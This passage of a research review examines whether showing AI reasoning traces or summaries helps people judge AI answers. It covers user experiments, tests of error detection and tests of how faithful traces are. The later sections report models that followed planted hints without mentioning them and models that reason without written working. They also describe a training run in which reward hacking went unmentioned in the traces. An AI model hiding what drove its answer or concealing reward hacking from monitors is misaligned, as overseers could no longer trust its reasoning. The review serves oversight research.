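Readers can check little of the reasoning behind a hiring recommendation, since the outcome also depends on a rating the AI did not have. Logic problems should suit displayed reasoning better, because they include everything needed to find the answer. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 participants ten LSAT-style logic problems, each with five options, next to a chat window. Participants had to send the AI at least one message about each problem and could then ask as many questions as they liked.

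| | Answer only | Reasoning summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Correct answers (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

People who saw summaries trusted the AI more than people who saw only answers, but they scored about the same. Each group had almost 190 people, and the spread of their scores gives a margin of error of about 0.3 problems on the difference between the groups. So if summaries improved scores at all, the improvement was probably no more than about a quarter of a problem out of ten.

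Summaries didn't help people recognize their own mistakes either. People who saw summaries were on average 6.2 percentage points more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, compared with 6.5 points for people who saw no reasoning. All three groups had Brier scores above 0.25, the score a person would get by reporting 50 percent confidence every time.

The total score could hide a change in how much people relied on GPT-5, which got five of the ten problems right when the researchers tested it beforehand. If a summary led people to follow more of GPT-5's right answers and more of its wrong ones, the gains and losses could cancel out, as they did in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong answers, so their result doesn't show whether the summaries persuaded anyone, though it is evidence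 against a useful benefit.

Even in this comparison, the conditions differed in one way besides the summary. After each problem, people who saw reasoning also had to say how useful it was, whether it matched the answer, and how confident they were in the answer. Those questions might have encouraged them to read more critically, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising.

People also found the AI more interesting and exciting to use when it showed reasoning. Those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores by more. Once the researchers took enjoyment into account, trust no longer predicted overestimation. The researchers suggest that people mistake a smooth, pleasant exchange for good performance. But participants rated the experience after they had estimated their scores, so those who thought they had done well may have remembered it more fondly.

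Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, so asking people how carefully they work doesn't identify careful users.

### Why the full-trace result is hard to interpret

The group that saw full traces did worst, with 0.72 fewer correct answers than the answer-only group and the largest overestimate. This result alone doesn't show that raw traces harm people's reasoning, because the group's experience also differed in two other ways.

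The full-trace and summary groups saw reasoning from different models. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from the same company, for the full traces. They chose problems on which both models averaged about 50 percent, but two models with equal scores can fail on different problems, and one may make its wrong answers sound more convincing. The timing also differed. The full-trace group had to wait for the trace to finish and then press a button to see the answer, whereas the summary group received the reasoning and the answer in one message.

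Fernandes and colleagues argue that the wait should have helped, because it gave people time to think before they saw the answer. It might also have tired them, or encouraged them to choose an answer from a half-read trace. They acknowledge both differences and say the study's cleanest comparison is between summaries and answers shown alone. The trace may or may not have caused the lower score people got with this model and interface.

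Participants' comments suggest that a long trace could do harm by being a burden to read. About 10 percent of the full-trace group found it one. One person described the responses as "so incredibly long", and another asked the AI to "dumb it down". About 35 percent of the full-trace group said they mostly took their answers from the AI, compared with 28 percent of the summary group. Only 21 percent worked out their own answer first, compared with 29 percent of the summary group. Both differences could be due to chance.

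### Five displays for questions people could not check

The experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati came closest to a non-expert user's situation. They chose physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that few participants could solve, taken from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgment earned 25 cents.

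About 25 people saw each of five displays. One showed only the answer. The other four added either the raw trace, a summary of the trace in fewer than 250 words, a one-sided post-hoc explanation, or post-hoc arguments for and against the answer. The last column below gives discrimination with a rough 95 percent margin of error.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (percentage points) |
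|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 ± 14 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 ± 14 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 ± 13 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 ± 13 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 ± 13 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every display than with the answer alone, and they did as well with the full trace as with the two-sided arguments. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided display "genuinely improves" this ability.

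They also describe the two-sided display as the only one with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw just the answer, but people who read the summary did both too. Summary readers accepted 66.0 percent of right answers and 51.0 percent of wrong ones, compared with 60.4 and 54.2 percent for people who saw just the answer. People who read the full trace also did both, though the difference on wrong answers was only 0.2 points. The one-sided explanation was the only display with which people accepted more wrong answers.

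The figures for the summary are not entirely consistent. Palod and colleagues report that people who saw the summary judged 56.2 percent of answers correctly. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that implies a discrimination of about 12 points, not 15. Both figures are above the 6 points for the answer alone.

### How much of this could be luck

Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so the differences are imprecise, even though they look large. If people would accept 60 percent of answers in the long run, the typical error in a sample of 100 is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. Discrimination is the difference between two such rates, so its typical error is about 7 points. Comparing the discrimination of two displays involves four rates, so the typical error is almost 10 points and the 95 percent margin is about 19.

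The full trace's advantage over the answer alone was 14.8 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 34. The range for the two-sided display is nearly the same. Across all four displays, average discrimination was 12 points higher than for the answer alone, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the combined result also doesn't establish whether the displays improve discrimination.

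These margins are probably too narrow, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The researchers also gave everyone the same four problems, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, and drew the other four at random, so half of the judgments of wrong answers concern the same two problems. If either problem had an unusually clumsy trace, the display would look more helpful than it would with other problems.

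The clearest change is that people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace (75.0 percent) or a one-sided explanation (74.0 percent) than when they saw only the answer (60.4 percent). A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the trace and 0.04 for the explanation. These results are tentative because the table allows many comparisons, and some p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The changes in how often people accepted wrong answers are all small enough to be due to chance.

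The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether traces help people or whether they persuade indiscriminately, although the best guess from these figures is that they help. Researchers would need at least 80 people per display, more than three times as many as Palod and colleagues had, to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference.

### Traces that put readers off

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Combining these replies with the reported error rates gives separate acceptance rates for displays that participants called helpful and those they didn't.

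| Display and participant's opinion | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Full trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| Arguments on both sides, helpful | 73% | 45% |
| Arguments on both sides, not helpful | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. This supports the researchers' worry about fluent reasoning. People called 43.5 percent of the traces unhelpful, and in those cases they rejected most of the wrong answers and accepted about half of the right ones. These cases seem to account for much of people's overall ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when shown a trace.

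Palod and colleagues warn that the better judgments that accompanied unhelpful traces are not evidence that the traces were good explanations. But reasoning that looks bad when the answer is wrong helps users decide whether to accept the answer, even if it is unpleasant to read. A summary could remove this signal by turning a confused trace into a clear paragraph. That may be why discrimination was somewhat lower with the summary than with the trace, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

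Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may also have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Researchers could rule this out by asking people to rate the reasoning before they see the answer.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the displays were. They called 83 percent of the one-sided explanations helpful, but only 56.5 percent of the traces. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 50 people, who preferred reasoning organized into plans or subproblems, although plain step-by-step text better helped them find errors.

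### How familiar people were with the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they then correctly judged the AI's answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | One-sided explanation | Full trace | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
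| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

The bottom row matters most for non-expert users. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would produce 50 percent correct judgments. People who couldn't solve a problem and saw only the answer did no better than guessing. They did somewhat better with a trace, a summary or arguments on both sides, and Palod and colleagues write that explanations are always helpful to people in this position. That fits poorly with their broader conclusion that traces persuade without informing.

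People who might have solved the problem gained little from a summary and more from the longer displays, perhaps because they knew enough to follow a full argument but not enough to fill in the steps a summary leaves out. People who already knew the answer did best with no display or a summary. Some of them may have abandoned a correct judgment after reading a long trace or a list of possible objections.

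All of this is speculative, because dividing a small study into 15 groups leaves very few judgments in some of them. A figure of 61.5 percent, for example, could mean 8 correct judgments out of 13. Future studies could test whether the breakdown holds, but it is too weak a basis for a company to design different displays for different users.

### Arguments for and against the answer

The two-sided display deserves a larger test, even though the full trace matched it, because it was the only display that didn't change how often people accepted answers overall. They accepted 57.3 percent of answers with or without it, but with it they accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. By contrast, mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more skeptical of both good and bad research.

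The arguments against an answer sometimes describe only possible errors. In one problem, R1 correctly found the value of an integral. The case against its answer listed slips that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in an intermediate step, without showing that R1 had made any of them. If the answer had been wrong, the same instructions might have led the model to find the actual mistake. Readers who can't do the calculation could still benefit if they notice whether an objection identifies a specific line or only lists possible errors, but nobody has tested whether they notice this.

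Showing people an AI's two most likely answers can help or mislead them. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), it helps when it reduces the work of checking, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific claim, and fails when the second answer is a tempting distraction. In Bansal's experiment, arguments for the two most likely answers didn't improve accuracy.

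The choice between a trace and a two-sided display also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If both acceptance rates stayed the same with a system that is right 95 percent of the time, people who saw the trace would judge about 74 percent of answers correctly, compared with 67 percent for people who saw both sides, because they would reject fewer right answers. But they would also accept 54 of every 100 wrong answers, compared with 47 for people who saw both sides. In a medical setting, accepting those seven additional wrong answers could matter more than rejecting a larger number of right ones, while someone checking facts for a quiz might prefer the trace.

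### Why two LSAT experiments disagree

Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries didn't improve people's scores on LSAT problems. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, written explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised scores on the same kind of problem by 24 percentage points.

| | Experiment with explanations | Experiment with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | University students in STEM fields | US adults recruited online |
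| People per group | 20 | Almost 190 |
| AI's accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Score with the answer only | 48.5% | 61.8% |
| Score with written reasoning | 72.5% | 61.1% |
| Text shown | One or two sentences on each option | A short summary of the model's reasoning |
| Promised reward | Payment for each correct answer | A bonus for correctly estimating one's own score |

Sample size can't easily explain the disagreement. Cohen's groups were small, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the gain was at least 10 points. Fernandes's data are consistent with a gain of no more than 2 or 3 points.

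But the two groups had different amounts of room to improve. Students who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers scored 11.5 points below the AI, so they could improve a lot just by following it more often. Fernandes's answer-only group scored almost 12 points above the AI. Even if they had accepted every correct AI answer, they must also have solved more than one of the five problems the AI got wrong. They were already using the AI fairly well, so a summary had less room to help.

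The difference in incentives may have mattered too. Cohen's students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, while Fernandes and colleagues paid by the hour and offered 40 pence to anyone who estimated their own score exactly. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, so Cohen's students probably had a stronger reason to read the explanations closely.

Language is another possibility. Cohen and colleagues required their students to know English but didn't test them, and many were probably reading the problems in a second language. An explanation that restates what each option means could have helped them understand the question itself. Most of Fernandes's participants were native speakers, who would have needed that help less.

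But pay and language can't explain why Cohen's students scored only 55.5 percent when they read explanations based on a test preparation guide. Something about ChatGPT-5's text must have caused much of the difference.

The most likely explanation is still that ChatGPT-5 commented on every option, which let students compare them. A summary of the model's reasoning describes how the model reached one answer and may include little about the others. In the hiring experiment, the rewritten reasoning retained only the points that supported the recommendation.

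Researchers could test whether comments on every option explain the gain by giving people the same answers from the same model, and the same pay for correct judgments, with either a summary of the model's trace or a comment on every option. If the comments do explain it, a company could offer them without showing any of the trace, because a model can write them after it has answered. They would be harder to provide outside multiple-choice tests. Someone who asks a chatbot why their knee hurts has no list of options, so the model would first have to come up with possible causes, including the right one.

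## Experiments on whether readers find errors in displayed reasoning

Most of the experiments so far recorded whether people accepted an answer. Their results reveal little about why people rejected one, because someone who spots a mistake in the fourth step gives the same response as someone with a vague suspicion. Other studies test directly whether readers notice mistakes in the reasoning.

The researchers take reasoning they have checked and plant an error in it. In the trace for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, they could change "leaves 147" to "leaves 157". Readers then say whether the text they see, altered or original, contains an error. The detection rate is the share of flawed texts in which they report an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts in which they do. Both rates are necessary because a reader who reports an error in every text would have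 a perfect detection rate.

### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one image, a short description of a situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original reasoning. In some versions, the researchers removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. In others, they made the text contradict itself or added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

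Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The revised version of the paper gives these results:

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
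| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported contradictions about 54 percentage points more often than they reported errors in sound reasoning. They reported missing steps only 24 points more often. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice a missing step, a reader needs some idea of what should have been there, and non-expert users tend to lack that knowledge. The earlier argument that 7 is the greatest common divisor is missing a step in this way.

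However, Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing sentence too obvious to need stating. People skip obvious steps in ordinary conversation, so these participants could have supplied the step themselves and reasonably found nothing wrong. Asking all participants what was missing would have distinguished this group from those who never noticed the gap.

Average trust was 3.12 when people missed an error, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, and 1.99 when they reported one. People who already distrusted the system may have been quicker to report an error, so this difference doesn't prove that noticing the error caused the distrust.

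AI models have trouble with missing steps too. When asked whether the same reasoning contained an error, six models caught 30 to 68 percent of the missing steps and 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. An AI judge found 31 percent of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors. It found 79 percent when given definitions of the three error types, without raising more false alarms. When the researchers told it to look specifically for a missing premise, it found 90 percent but also reported errors in half of the texts whose reasoning was sound. Park and colleagues did not test whether similar instructions would help people.

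### How often real reasoning leaves steps out

Missing steps are a bigger concern if models often leave steps out. Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models for 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Omissions were the most common type, at roughly 56 to 68 percent. They describe this as a share of all the explanations, but a separate check found errors of any kind in only 19 to 26 percent of GPT-5.2's explanations, so it is probably the share of errors that were omissions.

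Using the same instructions, the judge also reported errors in 20 percent of the texts that people had verified as sound. At that rate, it would report errors in about a fifth of GPT-5.2's explanations even if all of them were sound. The human checkers' disagreements about sound texts were mostly over borderline omissions, so false alarms could inflate the count of omissions in particular. Two people who reviewed a sample of the classifications reached 92 percent agreement, which is somewhat reassuring. Omissions are plausibly the most common error in real output, but this evidence doesn't establish how common they are.

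When a commercial product shows a summary of the model's reasoning, a reader who notices a missing step cannot tell whether the model skipped it or the summarizer cut it. A full trace may also leave out what drove the answer.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "seems", and the confident version used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Readers reported errors in 50.4 percent of hedged texts, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. Tone hardly changed readers' trust or agreement.

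The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages appear to include the sound texts, since the four rates in the table above average about 48 percent and the three for flawed texts average 58 percent. Confident wording may therefore have also reduced false alarms, making readers less suspicious in general but not necessarily worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The drop was largest for missing steps, though, which suggests that confident wording made readers miss some real errors.

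In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more explicit signal, a closing statement of confidence or doubt. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with an AI's answer and its step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales contained a planted flaw. A third of all the rationales ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", a third ended with an admission of doubt, and the rest had neither.

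| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 |
| Stated certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 |
| Stated doubt | 84% | 3.75 |

The researchers attached each version of the closing sentence equally often to sound and flawed rationales, so it gave readers no information about whether the rationale was sound. Even so, acceptance differed by 12 points between stated certainty and stated doubt, compared with 8 points between sound and flawed rationales. Such a sentence could help users if it reflected the model's actual probability of being right, as the matched wording did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but otherwise it changes their trust for no good reason.

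Trust rose with stated certainty in Sun's experiment but did not rise with confident wording in Park's. This may be because Sun's participants saw all three versions and could compare them, while each of Park's saw only one text. A direct statement of confidence is also easier to notice than a few adverbs.

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the user pressed a button. They found no significant differences, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

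### Preferred formats and effective ones

Developers can also change how the reasoning is organized. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 answer factual questions and solve arithmetic problems and logic puzzles in six formats. Fifty students looked for planted errors in the solution to one problem, which they saw in all six formats. They later chose the format they found most helpful overall, except for five who saw no difference.

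| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Pointed to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| A series of subproblems | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
| A direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
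| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |

The last column counts only readers who picked out a particular step in a flawed text. Readers were far better at locating the error in plain text than in the plan format (p ≈ 0.004 in a simple test). The difference in false alarms, two against five, could easily be due to chance.

Lim and colleagues emphasize that students preferred a format that worked poorly for them, but the plan format won by only two votes. The students' overall preference was a poor guide to which format worked, but many recognized the strength of plain text when asked specifically about errors. Sixteen said plain text made errors easiest to detect, while only six chose the plan.

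Readers may have noticed the error but been unsure where it began, because a plan and its execution cover the same material. This would fit with another result. In every format, readers responded to between 92 and 96 percent of flawed texts by either picking a step or saying they could not tell where the error was.

These high rates probably overstate what chatbot users would notice. The students could compare sound and flawed solutions to the same problem, whereas a chatbot usually shows only one solution. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, never missing steps. All the students came from courses at one university, and many could probably have done the arithmetic themselves.

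*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Those who read ordinary text did worst, locating the planted error 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for those who saw the same steps as a diagram linking the quantities. The diagram version also had color coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps.

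The two findings are compatible. Lim and colleagues changed the model's text, adding plans and templates that readers had to work through, while Zhou and colleagues kept the steps and changed only how they appeared on screen. Extra structure in the text may hinder readers, and a clearer layout of the same steps may help them.

Zhou's results on judging whether a solution was correct are harder to use. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90 percent. Every group averaged less than that, from 73.5 percent for text to 85.6 percent for the diagram, and a tendency to answer "incorrect" would have raised these averages as much as careful reading. The results on locating the error are better evidence because guessing is less likely to succeed there.

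A better layout can also help people understand the reasoning without helping them judge the answer. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned traces from DeepSeek's R1 into two visual displays that grouped the steps into phases with short summaries. The 18 participants described the model's strategy better with these displays, and 17 preferred one of them to the raw text. But 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly with the raw text, compared with 16 and 17 with the displays. The questions were easy, which left almost no room for improvement.

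Real traces are often much longer than the texts in most of these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to examine a flawed trace. Several said it was too long, and four said they couldn't connect conclusions to premises because the trace kept changing direction and correcting itself.

The same researchers built a tool that marks suspect steps and shows the evidence against them. To avoid missing errors, it also marks factual claims when its sources conflict or it finds no sources. Users must then decide which warnings are correct, which may be as hard for a non-expert as checking the original step.

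### From a flaw in the reasoning to a judgment of the answer

The answers in Sun's experiment appear to have been right every time, so the 86 percent of people who accepted the answer despite a flawed rationale were not necessarily overrelying on the AI. In the published example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. A person who noticed the error and still accepted the answer made the right decision. The 8-point drop in acceptance means that the flaw led people to reject more right answers. Without any wrong answers, the experiment couldn't measure whether finding a flaw in the rationale keeps people from accepting a wrong answer.

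Park's experiment is more informative because the researchers paired each scenario with both possible verdicts. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the scenario's label in the dataset. These labels reflect a consensus among the people who assigned them.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
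|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

People reported more errors in every kind of reasoning when the verdict was wrong, including reasoning that the researchers considered sound. They seem to have rejected the conclusion and inferred that the reasoning was flawed. This may be sensible, because an argument for a wrong conclusion probably has a flaw, even if the researchers didn't find it. But it means that people often used the answer to judge the reasoning, when displayed reasoning is meant to help them judge the answer.

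The planted flaws also made people worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. With sound reasoning, average agreement was 3.3 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. With flawed reasoning, the difference fell to 2.2–2.6 points, mainly because people agreed less with right verdicts. The researchers had planted flaws in the reasoning for both right and wrong verdicts, so a flaw did not indicate that the verdict was wrong.

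Finding a flaw helps someone judge an answer only if flaws are more common behind wrong answers than behind right ones. Suppose a reader rejects an answer whenever they report an error in the reasoning, and notices flaws equally well behind right and wrong answers. Then:

> discrimination = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × (share of wrong answers with flawed reasoning − share of right answers with flawed reasoning)

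If 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones came with flawed reasoning, the second bracket would be 60 points. At the overall detection rates in Park's experiment, discrimination would then be about 32 points if the flaws were contradictions and 14 if they were missing steps. If flaws were equally common in the reasoning for right and wrong answers, discrimination would be zero no matter how many the reader found.

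How well a visible mistake predicts a wrong answer depends on the task and the kind of display. If a model shows every step of a calculation and the result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so checking the steps is worthwhile. A raw trace can also contain mistakes that the model later corrects, so visible mistakes often precede right answers too. A reader who rejects an answer at the first mistake would then reject many correct ones. A summary may leave out the corrected mistakes, but it may also leave out the mistake that made the answer wrong.

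*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests AI judges of mathematical solutions by varying the reasoning and the answer separately. Some altered solutions have damaged reasoning but keep the right answer, and others have sound reasoning with only the final answer changed. Another version replaces the right number with the same wrong one wherever it appears, so that the text consistently supports a wrong answer. Researchers could use the same design to test whether human readers find errors in displayed reasoning. Readers who check only whether the reasoning matches the conclusion would catch the changed final answer but accept the consistent error.

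## Tests of whether displayed reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A reader who catches every visible mistake in a reasoning trace may still learn little about the answer, because the model may have reached it some other way. Nobody can tell from reading a trace whether it is faithful, so researchers change something in the question or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### The hint test

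The most common method slips a hint into a question. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the hint is a sentence such as "My friend thinks the answer is (X)." Other versions replace the friend with a professor or a dog. *CRoS* (2026) explains how to score such a test:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
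3. Count the answers that change from the right one to the hinted one.
4. Find the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

If 40 of 100 answers change to the hinted one and the traces for 10 of those 40 mention the hint, the score is 25 percent. The other 30 traces give reasons for a wrong answer without mentioning the hint that probably caused it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported about that score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Claude's traces were longer on average when they left out the hint, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Users who take length as a sign of quality, as people did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, might find the less faithful traces more convincing.

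People often put hints into their questions, such as "It's fine to take these two together, isn't it?" If that wording changes the answer but the displayed reasoning mentions only pharmacology, the user will mistake a repetition of their own guess for independent confirmation.

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a hint the model was given isn't always unfaithful. The hint might lead the model to reconsider an option and find a new argument for it. The trace would be incomplete, but it would still show the argument that determined the answer. This explanation seems less likely when the model can answer correctly without the hint and the new argument supports a wrong answer.

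Other tests alter the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting traces short or adding mistakes to them. In the trace for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a researcher could change "leaves 147" to "leaves 157" and let the model continue. If the model still answers 21, the written remainder probably didn't determine the answer, although the model might have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

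Davies and Bearman (2026) say in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a single test can miss some kinds of unfaithfulness. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may also rely on the extra computation that comes with producing more text, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a set of tests covering all of these. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three had reported a comprehensive set.

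### Easy and hard hints on newer models

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave the hint test to eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they selected 60 difficult multiple-choice science questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts.

The simple hint was a wrong answer labeled as the answer in a block of data around the question. The complex hint required a calculation to find the wrong answer. One such hint was "(X + D) mod 4", where each letter stands for a number, starting with A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

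With the simple hint, all eleven models chose the planted answer more often than without it. For each model, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. So a planted letter could change many answers that GPT-5.5 usually got right, while the model gave other reasons in its trace.

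These figures can't show whether models have become more faithful since 2025, because the earlier 25 percent was a share of the answers that had changed, while the 38 points are a share of all questions.

When the hints were complex, unacknowledged hint-following fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its traces almost always showed the calculation. The likely reason is that a model can copy a letter without writing anything down but has to write out a calculation that is too hard to do in one step. If so, a trace is a better record of how a model reached its answer when the model had to write out the steps.

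The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation. Models may have ignored some complex hints because they couldn't solve them, or because they became less likely to follow a hint after spelling it out. The scoring also differed, because the trace had to refer to the planted answer or rely on it when the hint was simple, but only had to show the calculation when the hint was complex.

### How much reasoning models write down

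Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before it was about 6 minutes.

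The trend seems to come from general improvements in the models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out the steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

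Davies and Bearman review the companies' safety reports, which contain similar warnings. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Google calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but describes its traces as legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less of it in more powerful models.

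Many questions from non-expert users are easy for a model. For example, checking whether two common medicines interact mostly requires recalling facts, which a model can do without written steps. The reasoning that non-experts see may therefore be the least necessary for producing the answer, and so the least likely to show how the model reached it.

Dhoot and colleagues report a more reassuring result. They tested models with five kinds of hints that required a calculation, at three levels of difficulty. The models usually wrote out the calculation, even when they could do it without writing. For every combination of model and type of hint, the models followed the hint without acknowledging it at a rate of 30 percent or lower. The researchers suspect that training has made writing out the calculation a habit. If so, different training could remove it.

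### What training does to traces

A mistake at Google provided some evidence for OpenAI's argument that training reasoning traces to suit readers makes them less useful for monitoring. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

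Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning traces during training, so anyone who read only the traces would have thought the model was improving, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 at the end, and unmentioned ones would rise from 112 to about 459.

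In a comparable run without the penalty on the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in products. But the mechanism resembles what happened when American courts let opposing parties demand experts' drafts, and experts stopped writing things down.

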